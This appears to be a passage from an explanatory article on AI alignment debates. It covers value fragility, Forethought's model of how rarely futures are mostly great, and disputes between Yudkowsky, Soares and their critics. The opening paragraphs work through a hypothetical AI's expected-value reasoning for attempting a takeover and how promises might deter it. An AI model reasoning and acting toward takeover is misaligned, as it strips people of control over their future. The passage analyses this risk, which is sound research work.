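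The same essay examines which arguments about AI takeover depend on fragility. Suppose an AI values a future it controls at 1, a failed takeover at 0 and a future run by people at 0.99, and has no objection to taking over in itself. An attempt with a 99.9 per cent chance of success has an expected value of 0.999, so the AI tries to take over even though it values the human-run future almost as highly as its own. Fragility is needed only to explain why people would dislike the result, not why the AI takes over.

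If the AI would succeed only half the time, it tries only if it values the human future at less than 0.5. Fragility matters here because it can apply in both directions, so an AI whose values differ slightly from ours might find a human future nearly worthless. People could reduce the danger by credibly promising the AI part of what it wants. If the promise raised the AI's value for the human future from 0.2 to 0.6, the AI would no longer try.

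### How narrow the target may be

Grace's region of acceptable values may contain few that lead to an excellent future. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future has at least half that value, with extinction counted as zero. If a future falls short of half, a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

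The essay describes a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little suffering. This future might still miss most of the value that was possible. Its people might give digital minds much worse lives than those minds could have had, act on a mistaken theory of well-being, or stay in one solar system when they could have spread to billions of galaxies.

In a simple model from the essay, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The essay's definitions then give these figures:

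| Number of factors | Average value of the future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.6% |

The average score on each factor is 0.5 in every row. Whether the factors are independent makes a large difference, and they may not be, because a society that notices one moral mistake may be better at noticing others. If all five factors always had the same score, 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great.

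Forethought then examines which moral views make very good futures hard to reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources well used, a society confined to the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Limiting value does not necessarily make a very good future easier to reach. If good and bad things have separate limits, a vast civilisation can come close to the limit on good things and still lose much of its value to a tiny share of bad ones. On one version, devoting one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things would stop it from being mostly great. Forethought finds only a small group of views that make very good futures easier to reach, and considers them implausible.

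This claim differs from fragility. A future with 3 per cent of the best feasible value could be wonderful for everyone in it, whereas Yudkowsky predicts a future with almost nothing of worth. The essay's claim also applies to futures that people control. Its estimate excludes any serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcome, which could make even a narrow target reachable.

### The facts in dispute

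In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their case mainly on how training shapes an AI's drives, rather than on what a written objective leaves out. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its developers wanted and come to want something else. Grace's and Barnett's objections are therefore stronger against the early examples than against this later position. Sceptics reply that evolution could not inspect anyone's brain or choose what they experienced, whereas developers can read and change every number in a model. Their critics answer that developers can have access to the numbers without understanding them.

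The two sides therefore disagree about how closely a model's motives follow its training. Kovarik said he would become more optimistic if developers could build language models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters for inputs and outputs. Another participant in the debate over Barnett's post guessed that MIRI's side would expect ordinary engineering to fail once systems could produce plans that people cannot supervise. If that is right, success on today's tasks does not reliably predict success on later ones.

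They also disagree about how far a learned judgement extends beyond familiar cases. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the models then in development to propose an indirect answer, such as deferring to what people would want after reflection. Such an answer would be some evidence that a model could handle a problem its training data had not already solved, though failing to give one would not prove that its ordinary judgements were unsafe.

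Finally, they disagree about how much time people will have to correct mistakes. In her 2019 post, Grace described a race between AI systems gaining influence and people fixing the errors in those systems' values. An AI's values can start out noticeably wrong without determining the future if people correct them fast enough, but they need to be close enough to right at the start if the system gains control before people find the error.
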